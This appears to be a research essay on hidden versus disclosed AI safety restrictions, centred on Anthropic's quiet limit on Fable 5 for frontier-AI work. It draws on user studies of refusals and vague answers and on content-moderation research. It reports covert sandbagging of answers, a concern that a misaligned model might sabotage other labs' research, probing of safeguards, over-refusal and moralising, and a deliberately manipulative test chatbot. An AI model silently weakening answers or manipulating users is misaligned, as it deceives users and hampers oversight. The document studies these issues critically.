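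These measurements do not settle whether a model can feel distress. The reasoning failures matter either way, because they show that an attempt to weaken a model on one subject can disrupt its reasoning more broadly. Anthropic found and fixed that problem in testing. If a similar fault had appeared after launch, affected users would have seen confused answers with no sign that a safeguard had caused them.

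### The visible replacement

Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with the fallback it already used for hacking and biology. What users and developers see depends on how they reach the model.

| Access | What happens to a flagged request | What the recipient sees |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps | An Opus model answers | A notice, and a label naming the model that answered |
| Programming interface (API), by default | Anthropic refuses it | A refusal code and, usually, a category |
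| API with fallback turned on | Another model answers in the same call | The name of that model, and usually a marker where it took over |
| Some other Claude interfaces | An Opus model answers, and developers can't change this | An event in the session |

App users can turn automatic switching off, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The conversation then pauses when a request is flagged, and the user can edit the request or send it to another model. If switching is left on, the app moves to Opus after a flagged request and stays there until the user changes it back. The classifiers that flag requests check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

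The API's category for this safeguard is `frontier_llm`. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the safeguard. As with a blocked answer on Azure, the refusal arrives with status code 200, so a program has to check the `stop_reason` field to notice it.

Programs that use fallback can also fail to detect a switch between models. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, Anthropic can send later requests straight to the second model. Those replies have no fallback marker, because no model refused that request. Each reply still includes the name of the model that wrote it, so a developer who wants to tell users about every switch has to check the name each time. In a streamed answer, the first model may stop partway through and the second may continue from its text. If the application displays only the words, the user can't tell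 that two models wrote the answer.

Anthropic has kept the limits visible in later versions. Its help page covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and flagged requests about frontier development now go to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic now blocks requests that try to extract the model's reasoning, which is useful for distillation, instead of sending them to another model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version with strong hacking and biology safeguards, but according to the help page, the frontier-development limits also apply to it.

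Fallback also has a safety drawback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports automated tests for misbehaviour run with the classifiers and fallback switched on. Overall behaviour got slightly worse on several measures, because the models that took over were less well aligned than Fable 5.1. They were also less capable of giving dangerous help, so the worse results do not necessarily mean more harm.

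### The case for keeping a limit quiet

Anthropic apologised but defended its original reasoning. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's argument that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". If users are notified, they can tell whether a request was caught. Someone who keeps trying can gradually learn where the limit is, so the provider has to leave a margin and catch more harmless requests. Without a notice, the provider can set a narrower limit. Anthropic argued that this had let it release Fable quickly with very few false positives.

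The launch figures fit this account. In Anthropic's early data, the visible safeguards triggered a fallback in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions, while the hidden one was expected to affect 0.03% of traffic. The comparison is rough, because a session can contain many requests and the safeguards covered different subjects. But the visible ones clearly affected ordinary work. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding and command-line tasks, 20.9% of attempts hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3%, and Mythos 5, without those safeguards, scored 88%.

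Later evidence weakens the argument. Anthropic now charges customers for some refusals that come before any output, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It charges only in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest, which included frontier development as of September 2026. The company has not published the rates, and they are lowest only relative to those of its other classifiers. Still, the visible version was one of its more accurate safeguards three months after the reversal.

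A hidden limit is also harder to correct. Anthropic asks app users to report wrongly blocked requests, and uses the reports to narrow its classifiers. A programmer who received a deliberately weak answer to a harmless question would not have known to report it. So Anthropic would have lacked one of its main sources of evidence about this safeguard's false positives, which it believed were very rare.

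Keeping the limit secret does not completely prevent probing, either. A company with enough money can measure the quality of a model's answers and compare it with another model's. This takes more effort than reading a notice, but frontier developers, the main targets of the limit, can afford it most easily.

### Every poor answer becomes suspect

Jonathon Ready runs a small travel app and trains some of its AI components himself. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), he points out that ordinary software companies now commonly do work once reserved for AI labs, and that Anthropic had drawn no clear line between the two. If Claude gave him bad advice, he would not know whether the model was confused, his problem had no solution, or a hidden limit had taken effect.

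The strength of that suspicion depends on how often the limit applies to the user in question. Let *a* be the share of a user's requests that trigger the limit, and *p* the share of ordinary answers that are poor anyway. If every altered answer is poor, the chance that a given poor answer was altered is

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*).

Suppose 10% of ordinary answers are poor. That figure and the 3% and 30% rates in the table are illustrative. The 0.03% is Anthropic's estimate for all traffic.

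| Share of the user's requests altered | Altered answers per 10,000 requests | Ordinary poor answers per 10,000 requests | Chance that a poor answer was altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 3 | about 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3% | 300 | 970 | 24% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 700 | 81% |

At the average rate, a bad answer would almost always be one of the model's ordinary mistakes. But Anthropic expected the affected traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If 0.1% of organisations produced 0.1% of all traffic and received all the altered answers, the limit would apply to 30% of their requests. If they produced 1% of all traffic, it would apply to 3%. An AI developer in that group could reasonably suspect sabotage after a single bad answer.

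Ready could not tell which row of the table described him. Anthropic's low average gave little reassurance to someone whose work resembled the company's examples. If the limit were subtle enough that only half of the altered answers looked poor, the last figure in the table would fall from 81% to 68%, but the user would accept the other half as normal work.

A visible limit helps even users whose requests it never interrupts. If they trust the provider to send a notice every time the limit applies, they can treat a poor answer without a notice as an ordinary mistake. A visible limit ten times as broad would interrupt 0.3% of requests instead of 0.03%, but users would no longer have to wonder whether a hidden limit had affected the answers to the other 99.7%.

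Hidden limits could also conceal a fault in the model. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic considers the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. A developer who noticed Claude doing strangely bad work on a training system might have found early evidence of this. But if Claude had a hidden limit, the developer could easily dismiss the bad work as the result of company policy.

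Most of the evidence about trust in this case comes from public complaints by people who work in AI, rather than from controlled experiments. Some of them objected to the restriction itself, not only to its secrecy. Lambert, who builds models that anyone can download, accepted that Anthropic had the right to impose its visible restrictions, but asked why it had not built a classifier that openly downgraded AI research requests. Anthropic's replacement does that. Willison, however, wanted the company to drop the restriction. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Telling users about the restriction does not address that objection.

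According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's visible safeguards prevented several outside organisations from fully evaluating the model.

### Codex, ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over its coding tool Codex. When requests to the new GPT-5.3-Codex model looked like hacking, the company sent them to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI disclosed the practice in its documentation, but Codex did not at first show users when their requests had been rerouted. Some developers found out by checking which model had answered.

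In September 2025 OpenAI started sending some emotional conversations in ChatGPT to a different model from the one the user had chosen. It had announced earlier that month that it would do this when it detected acute distress. Subscribers who had picked GPT-4o, many for its warmth, noticed the change in tone and complained. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI believed the substitute would give these users a better answer, but they still objected to losing the model they had selected.

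Google's Gemini is an older example, and its fault was easier to see. In February 2024 its image generator produced racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, among other historical errors, and Google paused the generation of pictures of people. Google blamed tuning that was meant to make Gemini show a range of people but did not account for requests where a range made no sense. Outside researchers suspected that the system was also adding words about ethnicity to users' prompts. Users could not check this, because Gemini had no equivalent of DALL-E 3's `revised_prompt` field.

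| Case | What changed | General disclosure | Notice at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, first version | The model gave weaker answers | In the system card | None |
| Codex | An older model answered | In the documentation | None at first |
| ChatGPT | A different model answered | In an earlier announcement | Only if the user asked |
| Gemini | The pictures showed a wider range of people | After the errors became public | None |

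In the first three cases, the company had disclosed the practice in general but did not tell users when it affected them. After a general announcement, all users know that their answers may be different, but none of them can check whether a particular answer was affected. In Gemini's case, anyone could see that the soldiers were wrong. It is much harder to recognise that a mediocre suggestion for speeding up a training run is the result of a policy.

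### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution, its published rules for how Claude should behave, allows Claude to decline all or part of a task without always giving its reasons. But Claude should be open about declining. It should not give a watered-down result while pretending otherwise, which Anthropic treats as a form of dishonesty. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, whatever the business deploying it instructs.

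OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar default. Its models should not mislead users, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding.

These rules cover the model's conduct, so a safety layer can produce the result they forbid without the model breaking them. Suppose the layer adds an instruction to keep an answer vague without telling the user. Claude would then have to disobey either the instruction or its constitution. A steering vector or fine-tuned add-on that weakens Claude creates no such conflict, because Claude may write the best answer it still can and sincerely present it as its best. The user still gets a watered-down answer that looks like a full effort, and loses the chance to seek help elsewhere.

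Anthropic applies a similar standard to its models. In automated tests of Fable 5.1, it scores the model for "important omissions", which it defines as failing to mention facts that the user would clearly find important. A user debugging a training system would presumably want to know that someone had deliberately weakened the answer.

The visible fallback comes much closer to the constitution's standard, because users learn that Fable will not handle the request and usually get another model's answer. ChatGPT's routing in September 2025 is harder to judge under the Model Spec. The chatbot would name the active model if asked, but users with no reason to suspect a switch would not have known to ask.

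## How do users react to refusals, warnings and altered answers?

The programmers who complained about Fable 5 knew about its hidden limit. People who receive a silently altered answer usually don't know it was altered, so public complaints are weak evidence of how they react. Experiments that compare reactions to deleted errors, vague answers, refusals and warnings provide better evidence. Participants often preferred an answer that concealed a problem to one that pointed it out, but they usually rated the answers before learning what the researchers had hidden.

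### Readers trusted biographies more once the errors were gone

Do and Geyer ran the closest test of a safety edit. They asked 148 IBM employees to imagine being journalists who used AI-written biographies of little-known people, and told them that poor work could damage their professional reputation. Each participant read four biographies, with a Wikipedia link for checking, and judged whether one statement about each person was true. ChatGPT had written the biographies, and on average 43% of the facts in them were wrong.

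Each participant saw the biographies in one of five forms. The trust score averages six ratings of qualities such as the AI's ability and integrity. A right judgement means accepting a true statement or rejecting a false one.

| Form of the biography | Trust (out of 5) | Right judgements | Clicked the Wikipedia link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong facts highlighted in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
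| Correct facts highlighted in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong facts deleted and marked "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong facts reworded vaguely, with no mark | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Both ways of hiding errors led to significantly more trust than the other three forms. They improved judgement significantly only in comparison with orange highlighting, which had the worst result. Their gains of 8 and 12 percentage points over the untouched biographies could be due to chance, but the groups of 27 to 33 people were too small to rule out a real benefit.

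The study's edits were more accurate than any real safety layer's could be, because people had already labelled every fact as right or wrong and the researchers checked the vague rewordings by hand. The edited biographies therefore contained no known errors, and readers rated them as more correct. A real classifier would miss some false claims and delete some true ones. Readers might not notice those deletions, since participants did not rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete, and hardly any of them had heard of the people described.

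The judgement test also gave the edits an advantage, because when the statement was false, readers of the original had just seen it presented as fact and readers of the edited versions had not. The results suggest that people are less likely to believe a false claim if they never read it. This is a real benefit, but the results do not show that people would catch an error the layer had missed.

Do and Geyer recommend hiding doubtful content over highlighting it, but their results support editing more than they support concealing the edits. The marked deletions and the unmarked rewordings earned the same trust score, so the marks did not obviously reduce trust. To isolate the marks' effect, researchers would need to compare the same deletions with and without them.

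### A higher trust score can be a bad result

A trust score is useful only when compared with the quality of what people are trusting. Readers of the untouched biographies gave the AI a trust score of 3.22 out of 5, above the midpoint of the scale, even though almost half its facts were wrong. Editing removed the errors and raised the score to 3.87. But readers were rating the AI model, which had made the same mistakes in every group, so the extra trust was unjustified.

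Extra trust can also cancel the benefit of an imperfect edit. Suppose a model gives *e* wrong answers, the safety layer silently corrects a share *d* of them, and the user catches a share *c* of the rest. The number of wrong answers the user accepts is

*e*(1 − *d*)(1 − *c*).

Silently correcting answers can leave users worse off if it leads them to trust the system more and catch fewer errors. If a system without a safety layer gives 100 wrong answers and a user catches half of them, the user accepts 50. If a layer silently corrects 40 of the 100, a user who stays just as careful accepts 30 of the remaining 60. But if the user trusts the system more and catches only 10% of those 60, they accept 54.

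These figures are illustrative, and Do and Geyer found no sign of this effect. People clicked the Wikipedia link about as often for the edited biographies as for the originals. But the survey took only half an hour, and users might need weeks of good answers before they stop checking.

### Users like vague answers much more than refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 480 people in the United States rated answers to questions that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Participants played a role, such as someone who wants classic jokes for a light-hearted book or someone who wants them to offend people. Each participant rated eight question-and-answer pairs, for a total of 3,840 ratings.

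The researchers used five types of response. Each score below is out of 7 and equals the score for a full answer plus that type's reported effect.

| Response | What the user receives | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Everything requested | 5.38 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | General information, with no sign that anything is missing | 3.96 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
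| Redirection | A refusal and an offer of related help | 2.59 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Explained refusal | A refusal and a reason | 2.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Flat refusal | "I can't answer that" | 1.70 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

On all seven measures that Zheng and colleagues compared, partial compliance fell short of a full answer by at least 59% less than a flat refusal did. Reviewers similarly preferred OpenAI's safe completions to ordinary refusals. But Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as an answer that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", which is close to what Anthropic's hidden limit did to Fable 5's answers.

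Participants nevertheless rated these vague answers as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason. The vague answers gave no sign that they had left anything out, so participants could not take the omission into account. A company that measured transparency by asking its users could therefore score well by hiding its restrictions.

The questions were also mild, such as how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are, so a general answer could satisfy many people. Someone who needs to know the maximum dose of a medicine would probably be less happy with general advice to take it carefully.

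Participants' roles hardly affected their ratings. In the fitted model, people playing a harmful role rated a partial answer about a third of a point less helpful than people playing a harmless role did. Replacing the partial answer with a flat refusal lowered the rating by two points or more in either role. Participants playing a harmful role also reacted well to full answers. Designers therefore can't use user approval to decide which requests to block, but it can help them choose how to respond to the requests they do block.

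Earlier work also found that bare refusals annoy people. Wester and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Do and Geyer, compared a bare refusal with refusals that gave a reason, criticised the request, or steered the user towards something the model could discuss. Steering left users less frustrated and more satisfied than the bare refusal did.

### Training often favours the refusals that users dislike

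Zheng and colleagues also tested five reward models, which score answers during training so that a language model learns to produce the higher-scoring ones. They used GPT-4o as a sixth judge. Partial compliance often ranked last among the four kinds of refusal, and several of the judges ranked flat refusals first when the request came with a harmful motive. These scores may help explain why the nine language models in the study seldom wrote partial answers.

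The researchers conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance. But a low score may be appropriate for a vague answer presented as complete. The experiment did not test partial answers that tell users what was left out, which GOV.UK Chat's developers prefer. Such answers might keep most of the helpfulness while being honest about their limits, and safety-layer designers most need to see them tested.

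Current models tend to moralise more when they refuse. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, which complied at least partly in 21% of cases. When they refused, most models usually gave an ethical reason, which blames the user, rather than citing the company's rules or the model's own limits. Li and colleagues didn't measure how people reacted, but they warn that such wording could make users feel ashamed or provoked in sensitive conversations. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) examines refusals in mental health support, where the user's experience of a refusal can develop over the whole conversation.

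Moralising is a particularly poor choice for a safety layer because most blocked requests are probably harmless, so a lecture would usually reach someone who doesn't deserve it. A notice such as "A safety check withheld this answer" contains no accusation and makes clear that the decision came from the layer.

### Medical disclaimers have nearly disappeared

Models used to add many of their own warnings, especially about health. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, each asked three times. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of the 2022 model's answers and 0.97% of the 2025 models' answers.

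The researchers measured this decline by counting only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count "I suggest you consult your physician", though it would be the more useful warning for many users. They also accessed every model through its programming interface, so they would have missed any warning that a consumer app displayed around the answer.

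The 2022 starting point of 26.3% comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose rate varied widely by subject. It added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its mental health answers but only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 68.8% of its chest X-ray answers and about 26% of its answers on mammograms and skin photographs. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%, still below the 2023 figure.

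The researchers want every medical answer to include a disclaimer that adapts to how serious the case is, but their study did not test whether disclaimers change what patients do.

### General warnings change opinions more clearly than decisions

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people. Participants described a real dispute from their lives to a chatbot instructed to side with them. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement could also harm their relationships and well-being.

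The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The two stronger warnings lowered participants' trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11. But neither warning reliably made participants doubt that they were in the right, or made them more willing to apologise or make amends.

The contrast between opinions and decisions is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The stronger warnings reduced participants' belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 drop in performance trust. Only the drop in trust was statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a reduction in belief of up to 0.2 standard deviations. The warnings may therefore have had a small effect on people's judgement, but not a large one.

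*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people used AI advice to answer logic questions and estimate numbers from images. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlights on words generated with low confidence, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but people generally became no better at telling good advice from bad. In some groups, people became more confident after poor choices about whether to rely on the AI.

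Designers often worry about warning fatigue, in which people stop noticing a message because they see it so often. There is little evidence for it in AI assistants. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short passages with a disclaimer in various positions or with none, and found no significant effect of position. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. The ratings of the disclaimer's influence are hard to interpret, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.40 for a disclaimer in bold. Each person also saw only about ten passages, and the study did not track how their attention changed over repeated use.

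### Specific warnings work better, at least when they are right

Unlike a permanent banner, an annotation can give readers information about a particular answer. Do and Geyer describe a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which a model expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". Readers relied less on wrong answers and made more accurate judgements.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot a harmful hidden goal and had it advise 488 people. Some participants used an interface called DISARM, which labelled manipulative messages, highlighted the relevant words and explained the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people without the interface. They also rightly saw the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less reliable.

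Twelve people had tried a prototype first. They read the tags beneath individual messages and opened some for more detail, but rarely used a permanent side panel that listed every tactic so far. Several found the panel overwhelming, and the researchers removed it and kept the tags. For a safety layer, this favours a short notice next to the altered sentence, with an optional explanation.

The chatbot in this experiment always had a harmful goal, so a warning that it was manipulative was never a false alarm. A real safety layer would sometimes warn people about good advice, and an explanation could make a mistaken warning more persuasive. Do and Geyer's orange highlights also show that being specific isn't enough. The highlights marked the errors accurately, but readers who saw them made more wrong judgements than people who saw no highlights, a difference that was not statistically significant.

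Users also have to notice the warning. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent before a conversation made the chatbot less persuasive, but only 79.1% of those people correctly recalled the notice by the end of the survey. A simpler label identifying the chatbot as AI was correctly recalled by 97.8% of the people who saw it, but almost everyone knew the chatbot was AI without being told.

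### What people say once they find out

The closest evidence on whether users notice altered answers comes from advertising. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gave 179 people a chatbot that showed no advertisements, wove unlabelled advertisements into its answers, or wove them in with a small "Sponsored" link. With the stronger of the two models tested, people rated answers containing unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. Some mistook the product links for references.

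Opinions changed when participants learned about the advertising. Many described it as manipulative or intrusive, and some said they felt angry and tricked. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and only four clicked on it. In a later shopping experiment, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants found the researchers' full explanation at the end more informative than the "Sponsored" labels they had seen while choosing products.

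About 18 people in Tang and colleagues' study questioned the chatbot about the advertising. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise. The chatbot said no, and the person later complained that it had lied. Safety layers could easily cause the same problem. If a layer edits an answer after the model has written it, the model may have no record of the edit. It could then wrongly say no when a user asks "Did you change anything?", so the layer has to notify users of its edits.

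Tang and colleagues' results don't show how far trust fell. Participants rated the chatbot before the researchers mentioned advertising, then answered questions about advertising in general instead of rating the chatbot again on the same scales. Many people also dislike advertisements even when they aren't hidden, so some of the participants' anger may have had little to do with secrecy.

*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long et al., tested public health messages and found that readers did not suspect AI involvement when the text was of professional quality. Disclosing AI use from the start preserved the institution's credibility, but revealing it afterwards substantially damaged trust in the source. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports Schilke and Reimann's finding that people lost trust in those who admitted using AI, even those who said a human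 had reviewed the result. Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use.

These findings help explain why hiding an intervention can be tempting. Suppose a provider loses an amount of trust *D* by disclosing an intervention and a larger amount *X* if a hidden one is exposed. Secrecy then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below *D*/*X*. If *X* is three times *D*, that threshold is one in three. But the calculation treats each exposure as a separate event, while a single leaked document or a careful comparison of two models could reveal a hidden policy to every user at once. It also leaves out the harm to users who acted on weakened answers.

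### Hide an edit, reveal it, then measure trust again

None of these experiments hid a safety edit, revealed it, and then measured trust again. Some came close but stopped too early. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), for example, researchers secretly moved participants from a sound cybersecurity chatbot to one trained to give wrong advice. They revealed the switch only after the final questions, so they could not measure how learning of it affected trust.

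A suitable experiment would need at least four groups. Everyone would use the same assistant for a series of tasks, rate their trust in it, read a message from the researchers, then complete more tasks and rate their trust again.

| Group | First tasks | Message before the second tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unedited answers | Neutral information |
| Disclosed edit | Edited answers, with each change marked | A list of the changes and the reasons |
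| Silent edit, later revealed | The same edited answers, with no marks | The same list |
| Silent edit, never revealed | The same edited answers, with no marks | Neutral information |

Comparing the two silent groups would isolate the effect of discovery. Comparing the revealed group with the disclosed group would show how much of the damage came from secrecy, because both groups would get the same edits and the same list. The original group would show whether editing had helped.

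The second set of tasks should mix right and wrong answers, so that the researchers can see whether people who lose trust start catching errors or start rejecting good advice. The researchers should also record how often participants check a source, since a rating on a five-point scale may not predict what people do.

The experiment would have to be larger than Do and Geyer's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each. With groups of 30, they can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 180 people per group, or 720 across four groups, far fewer than Ibrahim and colleagues recruited.

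The edits should also vary. Some should correct an error, such as the paracetamol limit, some should damage a good answer by mistake, and some should deliberately weaken an answer to serve the provider's policy. People may forgive a hidden correction that protected them but still resent a hidden restriction. An experiment that used only helpful edits would miss that difference and could make hidden edits look safer than they are.

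## What has content moderation learned about silent removal, explanation and labels?

Social networks have faced similar choices for about two decades. They can hide a post without telling its author, remove it and explain why, or leave it up with a warning. Newspapers and scientific journals also have to decide how openly to correct their errors. Some studies of content moderation cover millions of posts, far more than any experiment with AI answers. In a few cases, users found out what a company had hidden from them.

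### Silent removal leaves people guessing

*Shadowbanning* means limiting how many people see a user's posts without telling the user. Twitter denied doing this and sometimes blamed software bugs for the restrictions. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) tested that explanation with data on more than 2.5 million profiles and found it statistically unlikely. Restricted accounts tended to be connected to one another, whereas random bugs would presumably have affected accounts scattered across the network.

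Ordinary users can't run that kind of analysis, so they rely on cruder signs. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 44% of people who thought they had been shadowbanned pointed to a drop in engagement, and 42% had checked from a second account. Checking from a second account can reveal that a post has vanished, but a drop in engagement is much weaker evidence because the post may not have interested people.

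Many people suspect they have been shadowbanned but can't confirm it. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) counted 94,173 suspicions from 52,539 people on a Reddit forum about shadowbans. Some of these people were probably right, because Reddit does hide users and posts in this way, but few could point to a cause. The most common cause, having written something controversial or antagonistic, came up for only 5.5% of users.

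When a post is silently removed, other people don't notice, and its author may not either. Reddit doesn't automatically notify authors when a moderator removes a post, and the post still appears on the author's own profile. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 people within hours of such a removal, and 41.8% of them first learned of it from the survey invitation.

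Some people who got no notice made up their own explanations, which researchers call *folk theories*. Many who had posted about politics decided that the moderators were biased or were silencing dissent. On TikTok, some creators believe the platform buries posts about marginalised groups, and they change what they post to avoid the suspected penalty. Secret moderation can therefore affect people the platform never restricted. Jonathon Ready's complaint about Fable 5 came from the same uncertainty, since he could not tell whether a bad answer was an ordinary mistake or the result of a hidden limit.

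### Hiding posts seems to cost the platform little

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each trial had 100,000 members, and Nextdoor filtered offensive content for half of them. The first filter acted only on comments that someone had already reported and cut views of offensive comments by 12%. The second scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither filter detectably changed how often members visited or how much they read and wrote. Members also wrote as many offensive posts as before.

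The researchers argue that the second trial rules out the first filter having been too weak, but the second filter had little to remove. Based on the averages in the paper, the first filter prevented about 0.28 views of offensive comments per member, and the second prevented about 0.25 views of offensive posts and comments combined. The trials measured offensiveness differently, but the second filter was clearly not eight times as strong in practice. Seeing about 0.25 fewer offensive posts and comments is unlikely to have changed anyone's habits.

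The trials also compared readers with and without a filter, so they don't show how authors react when a platform hides their posts. The filtering wasn't completely secret either, because members could see a switch labelled "Filter Comments", though very few used it.

An earlier Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, which Grüning and Katsaros summarise, did look at how moderation affected commenters' later behaviour. Facebook scored comments for rule-breaking and acted on those with high scores. Comments just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, so any difference in their authors' later behaviour probably comes from Facebook's action. When Facebook removed a comment and notified its author, that person became less likely to post similar comments. When Facebook only filtered the comment from view, without notice, the researchers found no significant effect.

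Grüning and Katsaros think the notice explains the difference. This is plausible because people can't learn from a penalty they don't know about. But removal is also a harsher action than filtering, and the study did not test removal without notice.

### Reddit's chief executive edits the insults

In November 2016 Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, edited other users' comments. Supporters of Donald Trump had been insulting Huffman by his username, "spez", on the forum The_Donald. The Next Web's *Reddit CEO secretly tampered with comments from Donald Trump supporters* (2016) reports that he used his administrator access to replace his username with the nicknames of the forum's moderators. The edited comments appeared to insult the moderators instead.

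Reddit normally puts an asterisk beside the time of an edited comment. No asterisk appeared on the user comments that Reddit's CEO edited, according to a report by Amelia Tait quoted in *Reddit's CEO Edited User Comments* (2016). Tait pointed out that a Reddit user had been taken to court two months earlier over comments on the site. If staff could rewrite a comment without trace, a court could no longer assume that the named author had written it.

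Huffman admitted what he had done, and about a week later he apologised, calling it an "attempt to troll the trolls". SlashGear's *Reddit CEO apologizes for editing comments, adds r/all filtering* reports that users were by then asking whether administrators were secretly editing other posts too. He had altered a small number of comments, but because his edits left no asterisk, readers could no longer tell from a missing asterisk that a comment was unedited and had to trust Reddit instead.

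A safety layer that marks some edits and hides others would create the same problem.

### People who get an explanation think the removal was fairer

In Jhaver and colleagues' survey, about 40% of people said they had received an explanation for the removal of their post. They were more likely than the others to consider the removal fair (standardised coefficient 0.384, where 0 means no link) and somewhat more likely to say they would post again (0.088).

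Whether people thought a human or a bot had written the explanation made no significant difference, so an automatic notice from a safety layer may work as well as a personal one. But people who learned something new from the explanation were more likely to see the removal as fair, and users learn almost nothing new from a message that an answer "triggered a guardrail".

The survey also found that people who had read a community's rules before posting were less likely to accept the removal of their post as fair. The regression results show this clearly, although the paper's abstract states the opposite. Some of these people had followed the rules carefully and could not see what they had done wrong. When a safety layer blocks a harmless request, the user is in the same position.

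These results are correlations. Moderators who explain their decisions may also write clearer rules or make better decisions, and they may take more trouble with people who seem sincere. Someone who thinks a removal was fair may also be more likely to remember the explanation. Only 8.2% of the people invited completed the survey, and they may have had stronger feelings than the rest.

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that people who received explanations for removals had lower odds of having later posts removed. A study of about 10,000 Reddit users, described by the University of Florida, linked removals to fewer later violations and found a stronger link when moderators gave reasons. Explanations may also affect onlookers. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) matched similar users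 in two large Reddit communities and found that those who saw someone else's removal explained later posted more.

None of these studies assigned explanations at random. Matching makes the bystander comparison fairer, but it can't account for differences the researchers didn't measure. The outcomes are also ambiguous. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) warns that continued posting after an explanation might mean that people had accepted the rules or had learned to get around them. A drop in later removals could also mean either, since moderators don't remove violations they don't notice.

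To settle whether explaining removals improves users' behaviour, a platform would have to remove posts by its usual rules, explain a random half of the removals, and have people who don't know which users received explanations judge their later posts. Until someone does this, the evidence supports explanations mainly as a way of treating people fairly, though the Facebook study gives some reason to expect better behaviour as well.

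### Warning labels work on the posts that carry them

Labels have stronger experimental support than explanations, because researchers can easily show the same headline with and without a warning. *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023) reviewed this research and concluded that labels reduce both belief in false posts and willingness to share them, generally across party lines. The size of the effect depends on the label's design and the content. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants and reached the conclusion in its title. Those experiments labelled a high proportion of the false posts, which a real platform may not manage.

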